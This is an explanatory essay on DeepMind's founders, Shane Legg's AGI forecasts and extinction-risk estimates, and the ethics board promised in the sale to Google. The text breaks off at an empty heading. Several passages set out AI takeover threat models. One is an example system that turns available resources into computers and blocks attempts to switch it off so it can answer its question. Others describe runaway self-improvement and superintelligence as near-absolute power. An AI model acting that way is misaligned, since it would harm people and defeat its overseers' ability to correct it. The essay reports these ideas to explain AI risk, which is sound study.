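# What DeepMind's founders said about AGI risk before 2022, and the ethics board promised in the sale to Google

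## DeepMind, its three founders and the debate they entered

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Google bought the company in January 2014, and in April 2023 merged it with another of its laboratories, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. People outside the field know it mostly for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

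Few AI researchers in 2010 took AGI seriously as a goal, and fewer still worried about what might happen if someone achieved it. Legg was worried and had said so in public lectures in 2009. When the founders were selling DeepMind, they asked Google for an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use, and Google agreed to both.

### The founders

Hassabis, the chief executive, was 34 when the company began. At 13 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. As a teenager he programmed Theme Park, a best-selling video game. After Cambridge he ran his own games studio, Elixir, from 1998 until he shut it in 2005. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby said in 2026, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, that Elixir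 failed because Hassabis demanded too much of its engineers. Hassabis then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he found that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. The journal Science counted that research among the ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a short biography from LCFI, a Cambridge research institute.

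Legg, a New Zealander in his mid-thirties, came to the subject earlier and more directly. He told TIME in 2023 that he was working as a software engineer when Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast human-level AI, persuaded him to take the prospect seriously. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under the theorist Marcus Hutter. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize, and he and Hutter developed a mathematical definition of intelligence. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, but Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and spread it with his former boss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

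In 2009 Legg was a researcher at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he met Hassabis, who also worked there. Legg became DeepMind's chief scientist. According to a 2017 profile summarised in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he spent much of his time hiring and choosing what the company should work on, while also leading its work on AI safety. Legg told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Once the company was running, he gave far fewer talks and interviews than the other two founders, so the public record of his views is fullest for around 2009 to 2011 and sparse for years afterwards.

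Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis, and TIME describes him as a progressive activist. The only founder without a research background, he ran the applied side of the company. From February 2016 he led DeepMind Health, which worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He later left DeepMind, and in October 2024 Business Insider listed him as chief executive of Microsoft AI.

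### "Solving intelligence"

The Times Magazine gave the company's mission as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else." Solving intelligence meant finding out how a mind acquires and uses knowledge, well enough to write software that does the same. The company meant "everything else" literally, and Hassabis told the Observer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy and macroeconomics, among other fields.

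In *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, an interview The Kurzweil Library published on 12 August 2010, he said he was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in copying its neurons. One gap he named was the step from perception to concepts, such as from seeing an image of a city to knowing what a city is, which no machine-learning method of the time did well. He planned to study how the brain does this and then build something with the same function in silicon, using whatever methods suited the hardware. He thought copying the brain cell by cell was at least 50 years away from producing AGI.

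In practice DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. Games suited this because they are cheap to run and always supply a score. Nothing in the mission statement concerns safety. Hassabis still stands by the plan. When asked at Stanford's business school in June 2026 how it had gone, he said that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

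### The terms of the debate

The people who worried about AGI in 2010 mostly worried that it would lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in almost every domain. A machine that could do AI research as well as its makers might improve itself, use its new abilities to make further improvements, and so pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. Futurists used the term "the Singularity" for the upheaval they expected to follow.

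AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* explains why Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks such a machine could be dangerous. He argues that the danger comes from its ability to make high-quality decisions, whether or not it is conscious. The goals that people give it may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Almost any goal also gives a sufficiently capable system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.

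An example in circulation at the time shows how the two points combine. Suppose someone builds a very capable system to answer a hard question, and makes correctness its only goal. More computing power improves its chance of being right, and it can always check its answer again. So the system converts whatever it can reach into computers, including the land and energy that people depend on. It also blocks attempts to switch it off, because it couldn't answer the question while off. The harm comes from a goal that isn't hostile but leaves out everything else its makers cared about.

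Around 2009 to 2011, "Friendly AI" meant AI that its makers had shown in advance to be safe for humans and their values. People now mostly use the term "aligned" AI for roughly the same thing.

Extinction risk is the chance that a technology or event kills all humans. An estimate of it means little without the time span it covers and the condition it assumes, and speakers often leave these out. In a 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits", but gave no time span. Later in the conversation he gave a double-digit probability "this century" for a different event, a "hard takeoff", which is a jump to superintelligence too fast for anyone to correct.

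A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and is most useful when it gives a probability for each date. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes an early example, in which researchers asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when an AI would pass the Turing test. A machine passes this test if its conversation cannot be distinguished from a person's. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Passing the Turing test is a different milestone from AGI as defined above, and many disagreements over timelines arise because people are forecasting different milestones.

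### A fringe subject

Those 21 people had chosen to attend a conference on AGI, but most academics avoided the term because using it could make a person look like a crank. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, both thought he was "pretty crazy" for his forecast and changed their minds only in 2023.

Worry about superintelligence was even more marginal. Most of it came from a small circle around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a Californian non-profit whose best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said he knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, "depending on how you count". He credited the institute above all with having pointed out the problem,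 and said that AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of it.

Karnofsky was unconvinced. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and argued that a powerful AI could just report what would happen if its user took a given action, much as Google Maps gives directions without driving the car. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and doubted whether the concepts "friendly" and "unfriendly" would fit whatever people ended up building. These doubts were reasonable in 2011, when nobody had a system to test them on. Tallinn replied mostly by pointing to the stakes. Because the possible loss was extinction, he thought doing nothing was much worse than starting too early.

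Legg knew this circle and shared its worry, but disagreed with its remedy. In a blog passage from August 2009, which the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces, he described the institute as believing that only one centrally coordinated effort, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that relying on a single, heavily constrained project "spells almost certain failure". He proposed instead a sort of venture capital company for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. In passages that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, yet imagined a single band of elite scientists building safe superintelligence in seclusion. If Mallaby is right, the founders may not have agreed on how many groups should build AGI.

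The circle's main public event was the Singularity Summit. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky at the 2010 meeting in San Francisco. The first slide of Hassabis's talk carried a small blue logo with the name DeepMind. This was the company's first public appearance, three months before its official founding.

### The first investors

Hassabis had gone to San Francisco to raise money, and he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who funded the Summit. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. According to Mallaby, he caught the interest of Thiel, also a strong chess player, with a remark about bishops and knights, then made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Mallaby says that Thiel paid $2 million for half the company, while Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including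 £1.4 million from Thiel. The two figures for Thiel's investment are close, since £1.4 million was about $2.2 million at the time.

Thiel made the company possible, but late in 2012 he stopped funding it, which pushed the founders towards a buyer. Accounts of why he withdrew differ. According to the *Book review*, he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, while Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was. Thiel was not investing for the sake of safety, and had said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long.

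Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, boasted of his stake in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have prompted Google to buy the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, failed, and in 2015 helped to set up OpenAI as a rival. Tallinn, an early investor and adviser, was the company's link to the people working on Friendly AI.

### Main dates

- August 2009: Legg proposes on his blog to fund several AGI teams.
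- 31 October 2009: Legg lectures at Birkbeck College in London and ends on a "Halloween scenario" for the early 2020s.
- December 2009: in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg gives 2025 as the likeliest year for human-level AI.
- 14 August 2010: Hassabis speaks at the Singularity Summit.
- 15 November 2010: the official founding of DeepMind.
- 2011: Legg answers questions about extinction risk in an interview with LessWrong.
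- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind and accepts the founders' safety conditions.
- 2015: DeepMind begins talks with Google about a separate legal structure, under the internal name Project Mario.
- February 2016: Suleyman launches DeepMind Health, to which he attaches a panel of outside reviewers.
- November 2018: Google announces that it will absorb DeepMind Health.
- March 2019: Hodson reveals the contract behind the ethics and safety board.
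- 2021: the talks on a separate structure end without a deal.
- April 2023: DeepMind and Google Brain merge.
- March 2026: Mallaby publishes *The Infinity Machine*.

### The evidence

What the founders said in public is fairly easy to establish. Legg's blog posts survive, and so do videos from the 2010 Summit. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described Legg's Birkbeck lecture, given to about 50 people, two days after it took place. Even records from the time can be tidier than what people said, though. Both parties edited the transcript of Tallinn's call, and the emails printed with it show Karnofsky asking why a line about the importance of preventing a hard takeoff had gone missing. (Tallinn answered that he had rephrased it to be more precise.)

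The board is much harder to study because neither company has published its membership. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. Hassabis declined to be interviewed, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the contract. The account of the contract's terms comes from only one person familiar with the deal, and the claim that all three founders sat on the board comes from only one other.

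Mallaby had far better access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' page for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and material from critics and rivals, including Suleyman, whom the page calls Hassabis's estranged co-founder. The book is the fullest account of the dealings with Google, but it consists largely of the memories of people with a stake in the story, in some cases recalled more than ten years later and after they had fallen out. It also contains small errors. The *Book review*, which admires the book, points out that Mallaby confuses Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation. A story that Hassabis and Suleyman both tell, despite their quarrel, deserves more trust than one that comes from only one of them.

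## Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI by 2028

TIME reported in 2023 that Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and that he had thought so for more than two decades. His own posts differ slightly from this account. In December 2009 he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had predicted 2025 for the previous ten years. He introduced the 2028 figure in that post, when he tried to turn his beliefs into a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the expected value, or probability-weighted average, was 2028 because he gave the 2030s enough probability to raise it. His 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036.

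In his 2011 interview with LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. On 31 December 2011, he posted that he was keeping his forecast of a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring anything as drastic as a nuclear war.

Legg first gave 2028 as the average of his forecast, and only later as the year by which he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. The 50% figure that people now quote comes from the interview. TIME's version is fair as a summary, since the date moved by only three years, but the precise claim of "50% by 2028" dates from about ten years later than Legg remembered.

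### Why he expected it

Legg began his 2009 argument with hardware, plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years. He used their scores on LINPACK, a standard test that times a machine on large systems of equations. Growth had been exponential throughout, although people had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that it couldn't last another decade. He expected about 10^18 FLOPS (arithmetical operations per second) by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with that too, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

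A reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the way engineers were building computers. Legg replied that a processor's energy use grows with the square of its clock speed. A core running ten times slower needs about a hundredth of the energy, so a hundred slow cores use no more energy than one fast one, and they do ten times the work on a problem that splits into parallel parts. Graphics chips were already moving toward many slower cores. The brain takes this approach further, with neurons that fire only hundreds of times a second.

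The next part came from neuroscience, which Legg was learning at the Gatsby Unit. He thought that, at a high level, the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI. It uses temporal difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps predicting future reward and corrects itself whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than predicted. The brain also switches between repeating what has been rewarded before and planning ahead with an internal model of the world. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he took its presence in the brain as a good hint that they were wrong. He argued that each such hint narrows the range of designs researchers have to search.

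That left the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on which perception and abstract thought largely depend. Legg called it the "really tough nut to crack" and did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon enough to be of use. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build a substitute using what he called hierarchical temporal generative models. Such a model learns from examples to predict how a stream of sights or sounds will continue, and its higher layers pick out more abstract features than its lower ones. In an AGI, it would take the place of the cortex and work alongside a reinforcement learner.

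The timing rests on Legg's guess about how fast researchers would replace the cortex. The hardware trend only removes an obstacle, and the brain only shows that a working design exists. Legg had also settled on 2025 a decade before he learned the neuroscience, so the argument supported a forecast he already held. He acknowledged that nobody yet had a design. When a reader offered a list of steps towards AGI, he answered that there were still "serious mountains" to climb in the technical details.

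In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a sceptical blog post from the time, Al Fin argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so people looking for the right algorithm have no working example to copy and should expect to take longer. This objection has held up poorly. AI has since advanced through learning algorithms running on ever larger computers, and nobody first had to settle whether the brain itself runs on algorithms.

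Legg's guess about the cortex has proved much more accurate. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, are "incredibly good sequence predictors". He said that a good enough predictor already solves much of the problem, and that adding search and a reward signal turns the predictor into a general agent. This is close to his 2009 plan. The gap he pointed to in 2023 was episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and still have it the next day, which the hippocampus provides in people. He expected fixing it to take a change of architecture and saw no big obstacle to finding one.

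### What the log-normal curve implies

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits a waiting time, which can't be negative but can be very long. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of one forecasting group's estimates, includes the argument that the distribution fits because a forecaster is about as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low. If the best guess is 20 years, then 10 and 40 are equally plausible outcomes.

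Two numbers fix the curve, μ for the centre of the logarithm and σ for its spread. If T is the number of years until AGI arrives, then

- the mode of T is exp(μ − σ²)
- the median of T is exp(μ)
- the mean of T is exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg did not say when his count began. Suppose that it began at the start of 2012, the day after his post, and that each year stands for its first day. Then the mode of 2025 is 13 years away and the mean of 2028 is 16. Dividing the mean by the mode gets rid of μ:

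16/13 = exp(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) × ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138, and σ ≈ 0.37.

It follows that μ = ln 16 − σ²/2 ≈ 2.703. The median is exp(2.703), or about 14.9 years, which is near the end of 2026. The 10% and 90% points are exp(μ − 1.28σ) and exp(μ + 1.28σ), about 9.3 and 24.1 years, or 2021 and 2036.

Counting from December 2009 instead barely changes these dates. The shortest span that holds 90% of the resulting curve runs from about 2018 to 2037, almost the same as the range Legg gave in the earlier post, so the blog posts are consistent.

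Legg's interview answers do not fit the curve. His 10% and 90% dates were 32 years apart in the interview but are 15 years apart on the curve. The curve gives less than 1% to the years before 2018 and less than 1% to those after 2050, while in the interview he gave 10% to each. A log-normal curve that passes near all three of his interview answers needs a σ of about 0.72, nearly double the original curve's, and would have its mode near 2021 and its mean near 2033. The assumptions can't explain the difference, because he set catastrophes aside both times.

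The middle of Legg's forecast stayed steady, but how sure he was of it varied much more. His published curve gives a chance of under 2% that AGI takes until 2045 or longer, while his interview answers imply about 16%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2045, that would be a serious failure for the curve but only mildly surprising given the interview answers. Nothing on record shows which he would have bet on, though he may have worked out the curve carefully and answered the interview quickly.

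### Carl Shulman's objection

In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether most people with comparable ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would cluster around the same dates. He thought not. In that case, he wrote, Legg could not put 90% probability on the years 2018 to 2036 without a good explanation of why the others disagreed.

Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had strong expertise in both fields and disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, presumably because he thought AGI dangerous. He added that Tenenbaum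 approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg expected to contribute little. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said he hadn't had a lot of exposure, and that the few papers people had sent him seemed "almost like philosophy rather than science".

Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg did offer the kind of explanation Shulman had asked for, which was that the dissenters were looking in the wrong place, but by his own account he had hardly looked there himself. His explanation might justify keeping 2025 as a best guess, but it is weak support for giving a combined probability of only 10% to all dates outside an 18-year window.

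Surveys from the following years confirm that his confidence was unusual. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a study guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the median dates from surveys of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reproduces the answers of highly cited AI scientists. The table compares both with the two versions of Legg's forecast and the 2009 conference survey, which asked about the Turing test.

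| Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve, December 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Legg's interview answers, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| People at the 2009 AGI conference | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI researchers, combined surveys | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Highly cited AI scientists | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The forecasts all reach a 10% chance of AGI within six years of each other. Almost all the disagreement is about how long AGI might take if it does not come early, and Legg's forecast ends decades before the others. Legg's interview answers partly address Shulman's point, whether or not Shulman had changed his mind.

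The other experts' forecasts may not have deserved much weight, though. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. The most common predictions were 15 to 25 years ahead. Legg's 2009 forecast fits that pattern, with a mode 15 years away and a mean 18 years away. But people usually distrust such forecasts because AI always seems to be about 20 years off, whereas Legg kept the same date as the years passed.

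Recent AI progress has also favoured Legg's forecast over the majority's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This counts in favour of an early central date, but it doesn't justify the narrow range Legg gave in 2009, since an overconfident forecast can still turn out right.

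### The side predictions

Legg also made some smaller predictions that are easier to check. One, that the world's fastest computer would reach 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, narrowly failed. (Al Fin reported him as saying that such machines would be commonplace by then, but Legg's graph showed only the fastest in the world.) In November 2020 Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by LINPACK score, at about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPS. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in May 2022. The record when Legg wrote was about 1.8 × 10^15, so he had predicted a rise of roughly 570 times, and the actual rise by 2020 was about 250 times. He had said "roughly" and "about", and Fugaku did pass 10^18 in 2020 on a related test that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in machine learning.

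His prediction of 10^20 before 2030 is less likely to prove right. El Capitan, which ranked first in November 2024, scored about 1.7 × 10^18. Reaching 10^20 on the same test would require a nearly sixtyfold increase in five years, much faster than the growth of the 2010s. Legg's forecast of human-level AI depends little on this figure, because he already thought in 2009 that hardware was no longer the bottleneck.

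In the post of 31 December 2011, Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, or by the end of 2019. He described a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed in, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. After the eight years had passed, a reader revisiting the prediction knew of rudimentary learned versions of each ability but of no system that combined them.

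DeepMind came closest in 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato was more than two years late and could not process sound, which was on Legg's list. It also learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, and usually needed further training before it could handle a new task. Some readers still took it as confirmation of Legg's prediction. One argued that nobody had been trying hard, and that a team that did could have built something good enough in 2019. That may be true, but Legg predicted that he would see such a system, which required someone to build it. His prediction was wrong about the date, but it gave a good picture of what researchers would build soon afterwards.

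At the end of the 2011 interview, Legg was asked what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He thought AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and apply what it understood from one game to another. DeepMind's first famous result met part of that milestone. In 2015 its researchers published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but they trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing carried over between games.

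The other half came in 2024, when DeepMind presented SIMA, an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in commercial 3D games using only the picture on the screen and a keyboard and mouse. Versions trained on several games did better than versions trained on one. In a game they had never seen, they did nearly as well on average as a specialist trained on that game. The tasks were short, such as climbing a ladder or turning left, and far simpler than playing the whole game well. If SIMA counts as the milestone, the interviewer's five years end in 2029, close to Legg's date. But "really wide" and "getting close" are too vague to score this prediction properly.

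### "Minimal AGI" and the forecast today

The main forecast is also loosely defined. In 2009 Legg wrote only of "roughly human level AGI", and two years later he called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would surely be better than people at some things and worse at others. In 2023 he gave Patel a working definition, which was a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do. To test for it, he would first assemble a very broad set of tasks on which a system had to match human performance. Then he would ask people to look for anything that humans can typically do and the system can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would accept that the system was probably AGI.

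Legg later described to the presenter Hannah Fry a scale that begins at "minimal AGI", in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, an episode of DeepMind's own podcast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, this means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human thought, including rare feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. His test was much as before, except that the people searching for weak points would have months and full access to every detail of the system.

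What Legg called AGI in 2023 is plainly minimal AGI. It is impossible to settle whether he also meant this in 2009, because he never defined the target then. That reading is reasonable, since "roughly human level" ordinarily means something closer to a typical person than to Einstein, but it also favours him. If "human level" had meant the full range, his present view would put the likely date in the early 2030s, later than his old average but still inside his old 90% region.

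Both meanings of AGI are now in use at Legg's own institution. In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor and one of three directors. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a definition closer to full AGI. According to the essay, today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be ...".

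That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and executives at OpenAI were saying that AGI had already arrived, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature. As TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, a Taiwanese report of the interview, explains, he doubted that Astra could do most economically valuable cognitive work, which is OpenAI's own standard. He kept his figure for minimal AGI at 50% by 2028. (In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI when it happened. He has ended up on the doubting side himself, at least for now.)

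Two months later, on 25 November 2026, Legg raised his estimate. He put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

This is a bigger change from 2011 than the move from 50% to 65% suggests. In 2011 his 50% covered the next 16 years. By late 2026 almost all of that time had passed without AGI, on his own judgement, so without new evidence he would have had to lower the figure sharply. His log-normal curve put about half of the probability before 25 November 2026 and less than 8 percentage points between that day and the start of 2028. Given that AGI had not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving before 2028 comes to about 15%. Legg now says 65%, more than four times as much. Even repeating 50% in September was therefore a strong new claim about how close current systems were to AGI,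 and he based it far more on what he had seen of them than on his 2009 argument.

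## Shane Legg's estimates of extinction risk

Legg's dates for AGI matter much more because he thought it could be dangerous. He wrote about the danger in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, two years before DeepMind was founded.

### The 2008 thesis

In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg spent six chapters on the theory of intelligent agents before asking whether building one was a good idea. He wrote that researchers treated the subject as almost taboo and assured the public that the world's smartest computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. He argued only that nobody could rule out superintelligence, and that even a small chance of it was reason enough to start preparing.

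Part of Legg's argument was that the human brain, if it is a machine, is very unlikely to be the most intelligent machine possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and the wires on a chip carry them about 4 million times faster. Legg expected that the first convincing demonstration of general intelligence in a computer would soon lead someone to build a much bigger one. After that he expected the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

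Later writers picked up a passage from the chapter's final paragraph, where Legg discusses Lord Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this was perhaps too pessimistic about human nature, because power "amplifies intention", good or bad. But he wrote that if there were ever to be "something approaching absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close.

He said this followed from the definition, by which he meant his own measure of intelligence from earlier in the thesis:

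Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to earn in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. To score highly, an agent has to achieve its goals in a wide range of settings, which is close to what people usually mean by power. The score does not depend on whether the rewards are for anything good.

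The chapter gives no probability of disaster and ends with the hope that careful preparation might bring unmatched prosperity. Legg wanted to start preparing early because ethical thinking is slow. He pointed out that people debated racial and gender equality for centuries and that many still don't accept them. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg's thesis a $10,000 prize.

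### The Halloween scenario

Legg and Hassabis bonded over a lecture in 2009. Wood's account of Legg's Birkbeck talk on 31 October is the best record of what Legg was telling audiences at the time. The talk built up over 43 slides to a "Halloween scenario" for the early 2020s.

Legg assumed that by then petaflop desktop computers (10^15 operations per second) would be widely available. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and reproduce deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how reinforcement learning works in the brain. As a sign of progress, he described MC-AIXI, a program that approximates the ideal agent in his thesis and had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and simple computer games such as Pac-Man without built-in strategies. He had also asked researchers studying reinforcement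 learning in the brain whether they would have a good understanding of it before 2020, and they typically told him it would come well before then.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some would get results promising enough to earn them time on the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than desktops. An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might then become superintelligent quite suddenly, with unpredictable results. He thought the problem was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

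The scenario has held up well in outline. Deep belief networks fell out of use, but deep learning, which grew out of the same research, did what Legg had expected of them. Desktop machines reached a petaflop only in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Promising groups did get enormous computers, mostly in their own companies' data centres, and their systems improved over several years as they trained successively larger models. No one moved a finished algorithm from a desktop to a larger machine and saw it become superintelligent overnight. Legg's greatest worry proved correct, as the early 2020s passed without a practical theory of Friendly AI.

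One response Wood considered was to move researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, but this looked very hard because they were working independently all over the world. The other was to trust that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. One of his readers was less worried, arguing that very intelligent people are usually good and that a machine would probably treat humans like its stupid parents. Legg's definition of intelligence does not support this hope, because an agent can score just as well while pursuing a terrible goal.

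### The estimate of 5% to 50%

Legg first gave a numerical estimate of the risk in his 2011 interview with LessWrong. The interviewer was emailing experts to find out how aware academics were of AI risk, and introduced Legg by his thesis and his work with Hutter but did not mention DeepMind. The interviewer asked him for the probability of "negative" and "extremely negative" consequences from badly done AI. "Negative" meant human extinction, and "extremely negative" meant that humans suffer.

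Legg answered that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

The figure is therefore the chance that humans go extinct within a year of the arrival of something like human-level AI, given that the AI is badly done. (That condition comes from the question. Legg didn't repeat it, so he may have been thinking of AI in general.) It is not a chance of extinction this century, or by any particular date. A reader who wants one has to multiply:

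P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2028) × P(badly done) × P(extinction within a year, if badly done)

Legg gave 50% for the first term and 5% to 50% for the last, but no estimate for the middle one, the chance that AGI is badly done. If that chance is 100%, the product of the three terms is 2.5% to 25%. If it is 50%, and AGI done well is harmless, the product is 1.25% to 12.5%.

High estimates are still common among people who work on AI risk, but they often answer a different question from Legg's. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That estimate covers a broader outcome and a far longer period than Legg's, and it is not conditional on how well the AI is built.

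Legg's one-year window also leaves out slower disasters, and his next answer suggests that these could matter. When asked how quickly a human-level AI might improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence, he replied that the people who understood the system would probably scale it up first, and that the machine would be likely to take over its own improvement only after that. He had assumed much the same in the thesis and the Halloween talk, where people also make the first jump by providing a bigger computer. If people spent two years scaling up the system and it then killed everyone, his estimate would not include those deaths.

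Legg didn't know how fast things would go after that, saying it "could be very fast, could be impossible". He was unsure because even the best possible algorithm might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power. If a machine's first round of self-improvement makes it 10% better, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, it will never get more than 20% better. If each round instead adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit. Nobody in 2011 could say which case was more realistic.

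### Suffering, money and an arms race

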